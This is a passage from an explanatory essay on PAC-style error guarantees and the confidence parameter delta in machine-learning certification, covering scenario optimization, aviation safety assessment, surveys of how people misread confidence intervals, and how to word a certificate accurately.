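The true average can be far below this ceiling, because the derivation treats every model from a bad sample as always wrong and every other model as having a true error of exactly epsilon. For the threshold learner with 100 uniform points, epsilon = 3% and delta = 4.8% give a ceiling of 7.6%, but the average true error is about 1%.

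A guarantee that holds at every delta supports a better figure than any single pair. For a learner that fits its sample perfectly with a model from a finite class, the probability of a true error above $\varepsilon$ is at most $|H|e^{-n\varepsilon}$. Integrating this limit over $\varepsilon$, and capping it at 1 where it exceeds 1, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{err}(h_S)\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln|H|+1}{n} .$$

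For 1,000 models and 1,146 training examples, this is 0.69%. The single pair epsilon = delta = 1% gives 1.99% for the same learner.

For a finished model, the sample is test data, and the risk is that the model passes the test and then fails on the next case. In the 459-case test, a model with true error $p$ does this with probability $p(1-p)^{459}$. This is never more than about 0.08%, because an error rate high enough to make the later failure likely also makes passing unlikely. The 0.08% bound applies only before the test. Once a model has passed, its probability of failing on the next case is $p$.

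Most systems handle many cases, and epsilon's contribution to the total risk bound grows with the number of cases, while delta's stays fixed. The probability of at least one error in $m$ new cases is at most $(1-\delta)\,m\varepsilon+\delta$ when $m\varepsilon \le 1$. A camera system that classifies ten images a second handles 36,000 in an hour. With epsilon at one in a million and delta at 1%, the bound for that hour is about 4.6%. Epsilon accounts for about 3.6 percentage points, because every image is another chance to err. Delta adds one point whether the system classifies one image or 36,000, because the developer draws the training sample only once.

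A bad training sample affects every copy of the model trained on it. If a manufacturer installs one trained model in 1,000 aircraft, either all of them carry a model that meets the bound or none do. An average failure probability of 1% could then mean that 99 out of 100 such development programs produce a fleet that almost never errs and one produces a fleet that always errs.

### The price of a small delta

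Engineers can usually make delta small enough to have little effect on the total. In the 459-case test, making delta ten million times smaller, from 1% to one in a billion, raises the required number of clean cases to 2,062, about 4.5 times as many.

The longer test also fails more good models, unless the tester runs more cases and allows some failures. A model with a true error of 0.1% has only about a 13% chance of handling 2,062 cases without a failure. Allowing up to three failures in about 2,900 cases raises its chance of passing to about 67% and keeps delta at one in a billion.

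Control engineers rely on this low price in the scenario approach, a method for making decisions under uncertainty. *An incremental scenario approach for building energy management with uncertain occupancy*, for example, deals with running a building's energy system when nobody knows how many people will be inside. The engineer draws $N$ random occupancy scenarios and finds the cheapest plan that respects the limits in all of them. *An incremental scenario approach for building energy management with uncertain occupancy* (2019) credits the guarantee for such plans to Campi and Garatti (2008). If $V$ is the probability that a new scenario breaks the plan's limits, and the plan has $d$ adjustable quantities, then

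$$\Pr_{\text{scenarios}}\big[\,V > \varepsilon\,\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} .$$

The result applies to convex problems, where any local optimum is also a global one, and its standard form requires a unique solution. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) explains that at most $d$ scenarios are "support constraints", whose individual removal would allow a better plan. The number of adjustable quantities, $d$, therefore limits how closely the plan can fit its sample. With $d=1$, the right side is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the formula behind the 459-case test.

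A sufficient number of scenarios is $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+d\big)$. For ten adjustable quantities and epsilon = 1%, this is about 2,900 scenarios at delta = 1% and about 6,100 at delta = one in a billion. For this reason, *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) calls high confidence relatively "cheap" computationally, and *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes the confidence parameter as "inexpensive to tighten". The argument is that an engineer can set delta so low that only epsilon matters in practice. With epsilon at one in a million and delta at one in a billion, the combined ceiling is only 0.1% higher than epsilon.

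*On Repetitive Scenario Design* points out that each scenario adds a constraint to the optimization, and that some types of problem are hard to solve with many thousands of constraints.

Delta covers only bad luck in the draw of test cases. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the cases don't represent real use, perhaps because they all came from one site or because the labels contain systematic mistakes, and that the certificate may well be false if so. Before the test, the assessor's probability of a false certificate is then at most about 2% when delta is 1%, about 1.1% when delta is 0.1%, and still about 1% when delta is one in a billion. Extra cases from the same flawed source reduce delta but don't change the 1%, so beyond a certain point the assessor would do better to collect cases from a different site.

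### One clean run, many certificates

A model that passes 459 cases without a failure satisfies many pairs of epsilon and delta at once.

| Ceiling on the true error | Delta |
|---|---|
| 0.15% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 0.01% |
| 5% | Less than one in ten billion |

The model and the test results are the same in every row, so "99% confidence" is the confidence level that goes with a 1% ceiling, not a property of the model. Someone who prefers to quote 99.99% can do so by raising the ceiling to 2%.

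A tester who certifies only after a clean run can choose the row afterwards without harm. All clean runs look the same, so the tester can't choose the most impressive rows only for the luckiest samples. The tester can do that when the test can end with no failures, a few, or many.

Suppose 10,000 models have true errors just above 1%, and the test is long enough that a tester can make the chance of falsely certifying a 1% ceiling almost exactly equal to any chosen delta. A tester who always uses delta = 1% falsely certifies about 100 of the models. Another tester looks at each result first, then states the highest of three confidence levels that the result supports. This tester falsely certifies about 10 models at 99.9%, 90 at 99%, and 900 at 90%.

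Suppose users trust higher confidence levels with more important work, so a false certificate costs $10 at 90%, $100 at 99%, and $1,000 at 99.9%. If the tester fixes any one of these levels in advance, the average loss is $1 per model tested. If the tester instead sees the results and then chooses the strictest level they allow, the average loss rises to $2.80, because false certificates at all three levels contribute to it. Each additional level that is ten times stricter and has ten times as much at stake adds another 90 cents.

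A fixed delta guarantees that $\Pr[\text{bound false}]/\delta \le 1$. If delta depends on the sample, the corresponding requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{bound false}\}}{\delta(S)}\right] \;\le\; 1 ,$$

where the numerator is 1 for a bad sample and 0 otherwise. In the example, the left side is 2.8. One remedy is to list the three levels in advance and demand evidence three times as strong for each. With a 1% ceiling and no failures allowed, that takes about 110 more cases.

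E-values let the tester use any delta without such a list. An e-value for the claim "true error at most 1%" is a nonnegative score whose average over repeated samples is at most 1 for every model with true error above 1%. If the tester sets delta to one divided by the score, the requirement above holds.

For example, a tester can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.998/0.99 after each clean case, and multiply it by 0.2 after each failure. Each factor is the probability of that result at an error rate of 0.2% divided by its probability at 1%. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the average factor is $0.99 \times (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 \times 0.2 = 1$, and it is lower for worse models, so an unsafe model's score doesn't grow on average.

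After 459 clean cases, the score is about 40, so delta is 2.5%. Reaching 99% confidence takes 573 clean cases. The test needs the extra 114 because it is more flexible. A failure divides the score by five instead of ending the test, and about 200 more clean cases make up for it. The tester can also watch the score and stop at any time, because the probability that an unsafe model's score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

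The original 459-case test also gives an e-value, with a score of about 101 for a run with no failures and zero for any other run. It reaches 99% confidence with fewer cases because only a run with no failures scores above zero.

### What hazard analyses do with delta

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using PAC-style bounds in ordinary hazard analysis. An engineer would calculate a bound on a component's true error, work out how such errors contribute to a hazard, and compare the result with the highest hazard rate the safety requirements allow. Kaindl and Kramer argue that this is safer than using the measured error directly, and they are right, because the bound includes a margin for the chance that the measured error is lower than the true error.

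However, delta appears only in their definition of the bound. They don't explain how to account for it in the hazard analysis, so the analysis would treat the bound as if it always held. They also predict that the risks of these systems "will be precisely known", but a bound gives only an upper limit, and the true risk can exceed it.

Their procedure also repeats, with the developer adding training data and trying again if the bound is too high. As with repeated tests of one model, the chances of a false bound add up over the rounds. A developer could keep the total within $\delta$ by giving round $k$ a share $\delta/(k(k+1))$. If $\delta$ were 1% and each round used a clean-run test on fresh cases, the tenth round would need 926 cases instead of 459. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also lowers its confidence parameter at each iteration, and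 finds that the required number of scenarios grows only slowly.

Kaindl and Kramer want the extra data to include edge cases and near misses. They acknowledge that this may break the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. Lowering delta does not fix that problem.

Aviation regulators have gone further in connecting such bounds to safety assessment. In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a report on neural networks with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autonomous flight software. In the report on a follow-up project, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write that the 2020 report discussed how guarantees on unseen data would fit into a safety assessment, alongside runtime monitoring and filtering. They also warn that evaluating several models on one test set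 can invalidate the guarantees unless developers control it carefully.

In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024, EASA asks developers for "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and correctly defines delta as a "probability tolerance" over possible data sets. It uses epsilon slightly differently, to limit the gap between a model's error in development and its error in operation. One step of the paper's nine-step example procedure describes the bounds as holding "for almost all data sets on average over all inputs" and uses them to set safety margins. The next step converts the performance figures and margins into a failure probability. The words "almost all" are the procedure's only reference to delta, and none of the steps adds a term for it.

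The paper acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more work. In a paper prepared for an Asia-Pacific aviation conference, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask developers how their evidence "is linked to the safety assessment". That would be a good time to ask about delta.

Delta can arguably be kept out of the failure probability. Aviation doesn't usually assign a failure probability to software. It relies on a disciplined development process to reduce the risk of serious errors "to an adequate level of confidence". A bad training sample resembles a development error more than a random hardware fault, because it happens once and affects every copy. A regulator could therefore set a separate limit on delta as part of the development requirements. But that limit has to be small compared with the failure probability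 the safety assessment allows, or the assessment will leave out the larger of the two risks.

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter division of the manufacturer Leonardo, sets delta at 0.01% as a separate safety objective and subtracts only epsilon from the allowed failure rate. A prediction counts as a failure if it misses the correct value by more than a safety threshold. For a component whose failure could have "major" consequences, the allowed rate is 5%, so if epsilon is 1%, the model's error may exceed the threshold in at most 4% of test cases.

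Leaving delta out makes little difference here, because including it only raises the ceiling from 5% to 5.01%. Dalla Corte notes that the limit on delta also indirectly sets the size of the data set. Under the standard two-sided bound for a finished model, a margin of one percentage point requires about 49,500 test cases at delta = 0.01%, nearly twice as many as at delta = 1%.

The thesis also sets a looser limit of 7.5% for conditions in which the model performs poorly, such as flying at night in poor visibility, but subtracts no margin there. In its illustrative example, one such group has only 96 cases. The same bound would require a margin of about 23 percentage points for that group, so no result could meet the limit. Dalla Corte argues that adding cases to shrink the margin could make the data set less representative. The 0.01% therefore applies to the model's average performance over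 all conditions, and the result for night flying has no stated confidence level.

Treating delta separately would fail for stricter requirements. If the allowed failure probability were one in a million, a delta of 0.01% would raise the combined ceiling to about 101 times that figure. Lowering delta to one in ten million would reduce the ceiling to 1.1 times the allowed probability, but a clean-run test would then need about 16 million cases instead of 9 million. EASA currently accepts machine-learning components only outside the highest levels of criticality, so developers don't yet face the most severe form of this problem.

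Backup systems don't automatically reduce delta either. Two copies of one model come from the same training sample, so a bad sample affects both, and even two different models trained on that sample may fail together. If two developers train on independent samples, the probability that both samples are bad is at most $\delta^2$, which is one in 10,000 at delta = 1%. EASA tells developers in its guidance to check that components meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors. Separate training data make this more likely but don't ensure it, because both models may still make errors on the same difficult cases.

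EASA also asks developers to plan how they will record data in service and check that their design assumptions still hold. This monitoring can also reveal a bad sample, if someone notices the errors. If the certified ceiling is one in a million but the model errs in 1% of cases, operators will almost certainly see an error within the first 1,000 uses. If the model errs once in 100,000 cases, ten times the ceiling, it would take about 300,000 uses for operators to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error.

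## How is "99% confident" misstated, and what wording is correct?

Users of a certificate often see only a one-sentence summary, such as "we are 99% confident that the error is below 1%". For a model that has passed the 459-case test, this is correct if "99% confident" describes the test's long-run record. Many readers instead take it as a statement about the model and change its meaning when they repeat it. The table lists six common restatements.

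| Restatement | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "There is a 99% probability that this model's error is below 1%." | This is a posterior probability, which depends on a prior. |
| "The model is 99% safe." | It merges epsilon and delta into one number. |
| "99% of its outputs are correct." | It leaves out delta and turns a limit into an estimate. |
| "1% of certified models are unsafe." | Delta limits how many unsafe models pass, not how many passing models are unsafe. |
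| "If we retrained, this model's error would stay below 1% in 99% of cases." | Retraining produces a different model, and the test covers only the existing one. |
| "If we repeated the test, the model would pass 99% of the time." | The pass rate depends on the model's true error, which nobody knows. |

The last restatement is the least accurate. To pass the 459-case test 99% of the time, a model needs a true error of about 0.002% or less, which is about 450 times lower than the certified upper bound.

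The restatement about retraining is close to correct, but it wrongly treats a single model's error as varying. If a PAC guarantee covers the learning algorithm, a correct wording is "If we drew new training samples and trained a model on each, at least 99% of those models would have a true error of at most 1%."

These mistakes are harder to notice when epsilon and delta are equal, because "99%" could come from either. The same 459 clean cases also support a ceiling of 0.5% at 90% confidence. With those numbers, "99% safe" would become either "99.5% safe" or "90% safe", and the original phrase doesn't show which. "1% of certified models are unsafe" would become "10% of certified models are unsafe", which fewer people would accept without asking where the number came from. Writers can check their summaries by trying them with unequal values of epsilon and delta.

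### How often do trained people misread confidence statements?

The first restatement came up in 1937, when Neyman explained his theory of confidence intervals at the US Department of Agriculture. The economist Milton Friedman asked whether being correct in a given percentage of cases meant that the true value had that probability of lying between the computed limits. The Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* says Neyman quickly corrected him.

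The term "confidence interval" may be partly to blame for the misreading. Morey and colleagues quote the statistician Bowley, who suspected in 1934 that the "confidence" was a "confidence trick", and they suggest that "coverage procedure" would be more accurate.

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, measured how common such misreadings are. They gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students who had not yet studied statistical inference, 34 master's students, and 120 researchers at three Dutch universities. In it, a fictional professor reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. Respondents marked six statements as true or false, where "false" meant that the statement did not follow logically from the professor's result. They were told that all, several or none of the statements might be correct.

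Hoekstra and colleagues consider all six false. The table gives the share of each group that accepted each statement, in shortened form.

| Statement | First-years | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is above 0 with probability at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The mean equals 0 with probability below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the mean is 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
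| The mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with probability 95% | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| We can be 95% confident that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In 95% of repeated experiments, the mean falls between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |

The last statement contains the same mistake as the restatement about retraining. Each repetition of the experiment gives new limits, but the true mean doesn't change. The correct version, which the questionnaire left out, is that 95% of the intervals from repeated experiments would contain the true mean.

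First-year students accepted 3.51 of the six statements on average, master's students 3.24, and researchers 3.45. Someone guessing by coin flip would accept three on average. Only three of the 118 researchers in the analysis rejected all six, and coin flips would have produced about two. Researchers who rated themselves as more experienced in statistics did no better than the others.

### Were the statements really false?

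Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, objected that some of the statements are correct under other common meanings of "probability". Respondents may have thought of the professor's interval as people think of a coin that has been flipped but is still covered, which they give a 50% chance of being heads. Miller and Ulrich also cited three textbooks by statistical experts that use wording close to "95% confident".

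Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015) that the problem arises whatever "confident" means, and they replaced it with the nonsense word "bunky" to show this. Suppose the professor's interval is a 95% Student's t interval from ten measurements with a sample standard deviation of 0.21, and we then learn from a reliable source that the true standard deviation is 0.15. The sample overstated the spread by a factor of 1.4, so the interval is unusually wide. Among intervals from samples that overstate the spread by this much, 99.8% contain the true mean. The interval therefore belongs to one group with a success rate of 95% and another with a rate of 99.8%.

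They add that, even without knowing the true spread, wide intervals contain the mean more than 95% of the time and narrow ones less, whatever cutoff defines "wide". These groups are only semi-relevant subsets, which most statisticians tolerate. Someone who knows nothing else and gives a t interval a 95% chance of containing the mean is not making a gross error.

Miller and Ulrich are therefore right that accepting a probability statement doesn't prove ignorance. But the questionnaire asked what follows logically from the professor's report, which didn't explain how the professor calculated the interval. The probability statement doesn't follow, because some valid procedures produce intervals that you can tell contain or miss the true value just by looking at them. A later edition of one of the three textbooks dropped the wording that Miller and Ulrich cited and warns that the "95% confident"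 interpretation is "not safe in general".

The pattern of answers is stronger evidence of confusion. Morey and colleagues reasoned that respondents who shared Miller and Ulrich's interpretation would accept the first five statements and reject the sixth. Only seven of the 151 master's students and researchers did so, while 63% accepted the sixth. Many respondents also gave answers that contradicted each other under any meaning of "probability". If the mean has a 95% probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4, it must have at least a 95% probability of being above 0. Only 51% of those who accepted the first of these claims also accepted the second.

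### Ignorance or a firm mistake?

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) criticized the questionnaire's design in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*. Because every statement was supposed to be false and respondents had to answer all of them, a guess of "true" counted as a misinterpretation. They repeated the survey in Madrid with 313 first-years and 158 master's students, adding two statements they considered correct. They also asked the master's students afterward which answers they would rather have left blank. Of the 144 who replied, 18 would have left every answer blank and only 15 would have left none blank.

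Many of the errors in such surveys are probably guesses rather than settled beliefs, so a clear explanation in a certificate may be enough to help readers who would otherwise guess.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also conclude that the master's students were more inclined to accept correct statements than false ones, but this is less convincing. One of their "correct" statements gives a probability of 0.95 to the truth of the claim that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4. That claim is true exactly when the mean lies in that range, so this statement rewords the probability statement from the original questionnaire. When they removed the answers that students would have left blank, acceptance rose for all eight statements, with no noticeable difference between correct and false ones.

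People outside psychology also misread confidence intervals. *Beyond psychology* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,479 students and researchers from many fields in China, using four false statements about a confidence interval, and reports that 93% made at least one error. Answering by coin flip would produce at least one error about 94% of the time, so the answers to individual statements are more informative. In the version most like the Dutch survey, 56% of respondents accepted that the true mean lies within the interval with 95% probability, compared with 33% of those with degrees in mathematics or statistics. Training seems to help with this statement, but 48% of the same group accepted that the mean would fall between the original limits in 95% of repeated experiments.

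Respondents were also confident in their answers, averaging above 3.8 on a five-point scale for every statement. They were volunteers who responded to online advertisements, so the percentages may not apply to scientists in general.

Textbooks are a likely source of the problem. In *Improving the interpretation of confidence and credible intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) checked 23 introductory statistics books and found at least one misinterpretation in 21 of them. Fourteen attached the confidence level to a particular interval, and only four gave a correct definition. Hoekstra and colleagues are strict and count "we are 95% confident that this interval includes the parameter" as an error. The textbook writers may well know better and be simplifying for beginners. One of them, Howell, admits to having "worried and fussed" about the right wording for seven editions of each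 of two books.

### How machine-learning texts word the guarantee

These surveys asked about confidence intervals for a mean. The machine-learning literature has its own loose wordings for PAC-style bounds.

A slide from the University of Washington's *PAC Learning* calls a learning program probably approximately correct "with probability d and accuracy e" if it meets a condition "given any set of training examples" from the distribution. Taken literally, "given any set" fixes the training examples first, so the probability has nothing to describe unless the learner makes random choices. If d and e stand for delta and epsilon, "with probability d and accuracy e" is also backwards, because delta limits the probability of failure and epsilon limits the error. The slide also calls the guarantee a "double hedge", which is better because it tells students that there are two separate allowances.

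Recent papers also vary in their wording. Of those discussed earlier, *PAC Reasoning* does not state the random draw, and the proof by Chittepu and colleagues ends with a claim about the candidate model instead of the algorithm's output. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* and Haroon and Fleming word these points more carefully.

Adding a few words to name the random draw fixes most loose wordings. For example, "With probability at least 99%, the error is at most 1%" is clearer as "With probability at least 99% over the draw of the training sample, the error of the model trained on it is at most 1%."

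People may also ask a language model to explain a certificate. *Better ask ChatGPT?!* (Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil, 2025) tested GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3.1, models far older than today's best, on 26 common statistical misinterpretations. When the prompt included the statistical context, the models rejected 97% of the false statements on average. When the prompt was only a true-or-false question, they rejected 73% of the false statements, and 60% of the ones about confidence intervals.

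*Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests* reports that six language-model setups correctly labeled most of 25 false statements, and made far fewer errors when they judged one statement at a time. But even when the label was right, the explanation often contained a new mistake, such as an overconfident interpretation of an interval. Every statement was false, so a model that always answered "false" would get a perfect score. The explanations are therefore the better measure, and they are also what a user would copy into a report.

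### What a correct report contains

To interpret a certificate correctly, readers need the report to include the facts that "99% confident" leaves out. The table lists these facts for the 459-case test.

| Item | Entry for the 459-case test |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 459 independent test cases, with their source and dates |
| Fixed before the draw | The finished model |
| Epsilon | 1% |
| Delta | 1%, chosen before the draw |
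| Rule | Certify only if there are no failures |
| Result | No failures |
| Models and tests | One model, tested once |
| Posterior and prior | None stated |

In prose, the report could read:

> The tester drew 459 cases independently at random from the messages users sent in March. The developer had used none of these cases to build the model. Before the draw, the tester decided to certify a true error of at most 1% only if the model made no mistakes, and it made none. A model with a true error above 1% would pass this test less than 1% of the time. The tester ran the test once, on one model. The result does not give the probability that this model has a true error of at most 1%.

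The report should state the rule for issuing the certificate because delta depends on what the tester would have done after a different result. Suppose the model makes no mistakes, but the tester would have issued the same certificate after one mistake. A model with a true error just above 1% would pass that test about 5.6% of the time, so the correct delta is 5.6%, even though the actual run had no mistakes.

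The number of models matters for a similar reason. If a developer tests 40 versions, all with a true error just above 1% and each on its own sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 33%. Readers wouldn't know this from a report that mentions only the version that passed. To keep the chance of any false certificate at or below 1%, the developer could split delta equally among the versions, which would take 826 clean cases per version instead of 459. If the developer keeps the 459-case test, the report should state how many versions were tested and how many passed, so readers can estimate how many certificates might be false.

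Some readers will want a probability for the model itself. The report can give one if it also states the prior, as in "Starting from a uniform prior over all error rates, the probability that this model's true error is at most 1% is 99.0%." It helps to add the probability under a prior that a skeptic might hold, such as the 72% that follows from even odds on a true error of 0.9% or 1.1%. If the two probabilities are far apart, readers can see that the data alone don't settle the question.

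When space is short, a single sentence can still be accurate: "The model passed a test that a model with a true error above 1% would pass less than 1% of the time." This is longer than "we are 99% confident", but it applies the probability to the test, and readers don't need to know a technical meaning of "confident".

A guarantee for a learning algorithm needs different wording, because the training sample is what is drawn at random. For the learner with 1,000 possible models and 1,146 training examples, the wording could be: "When the correct labelling is one of the 1,000 models, at most 1% of training samples of this size lead the algorithm to return a model with true error above 1%." If the algorithm can also return no model, the report should state how often that happens.
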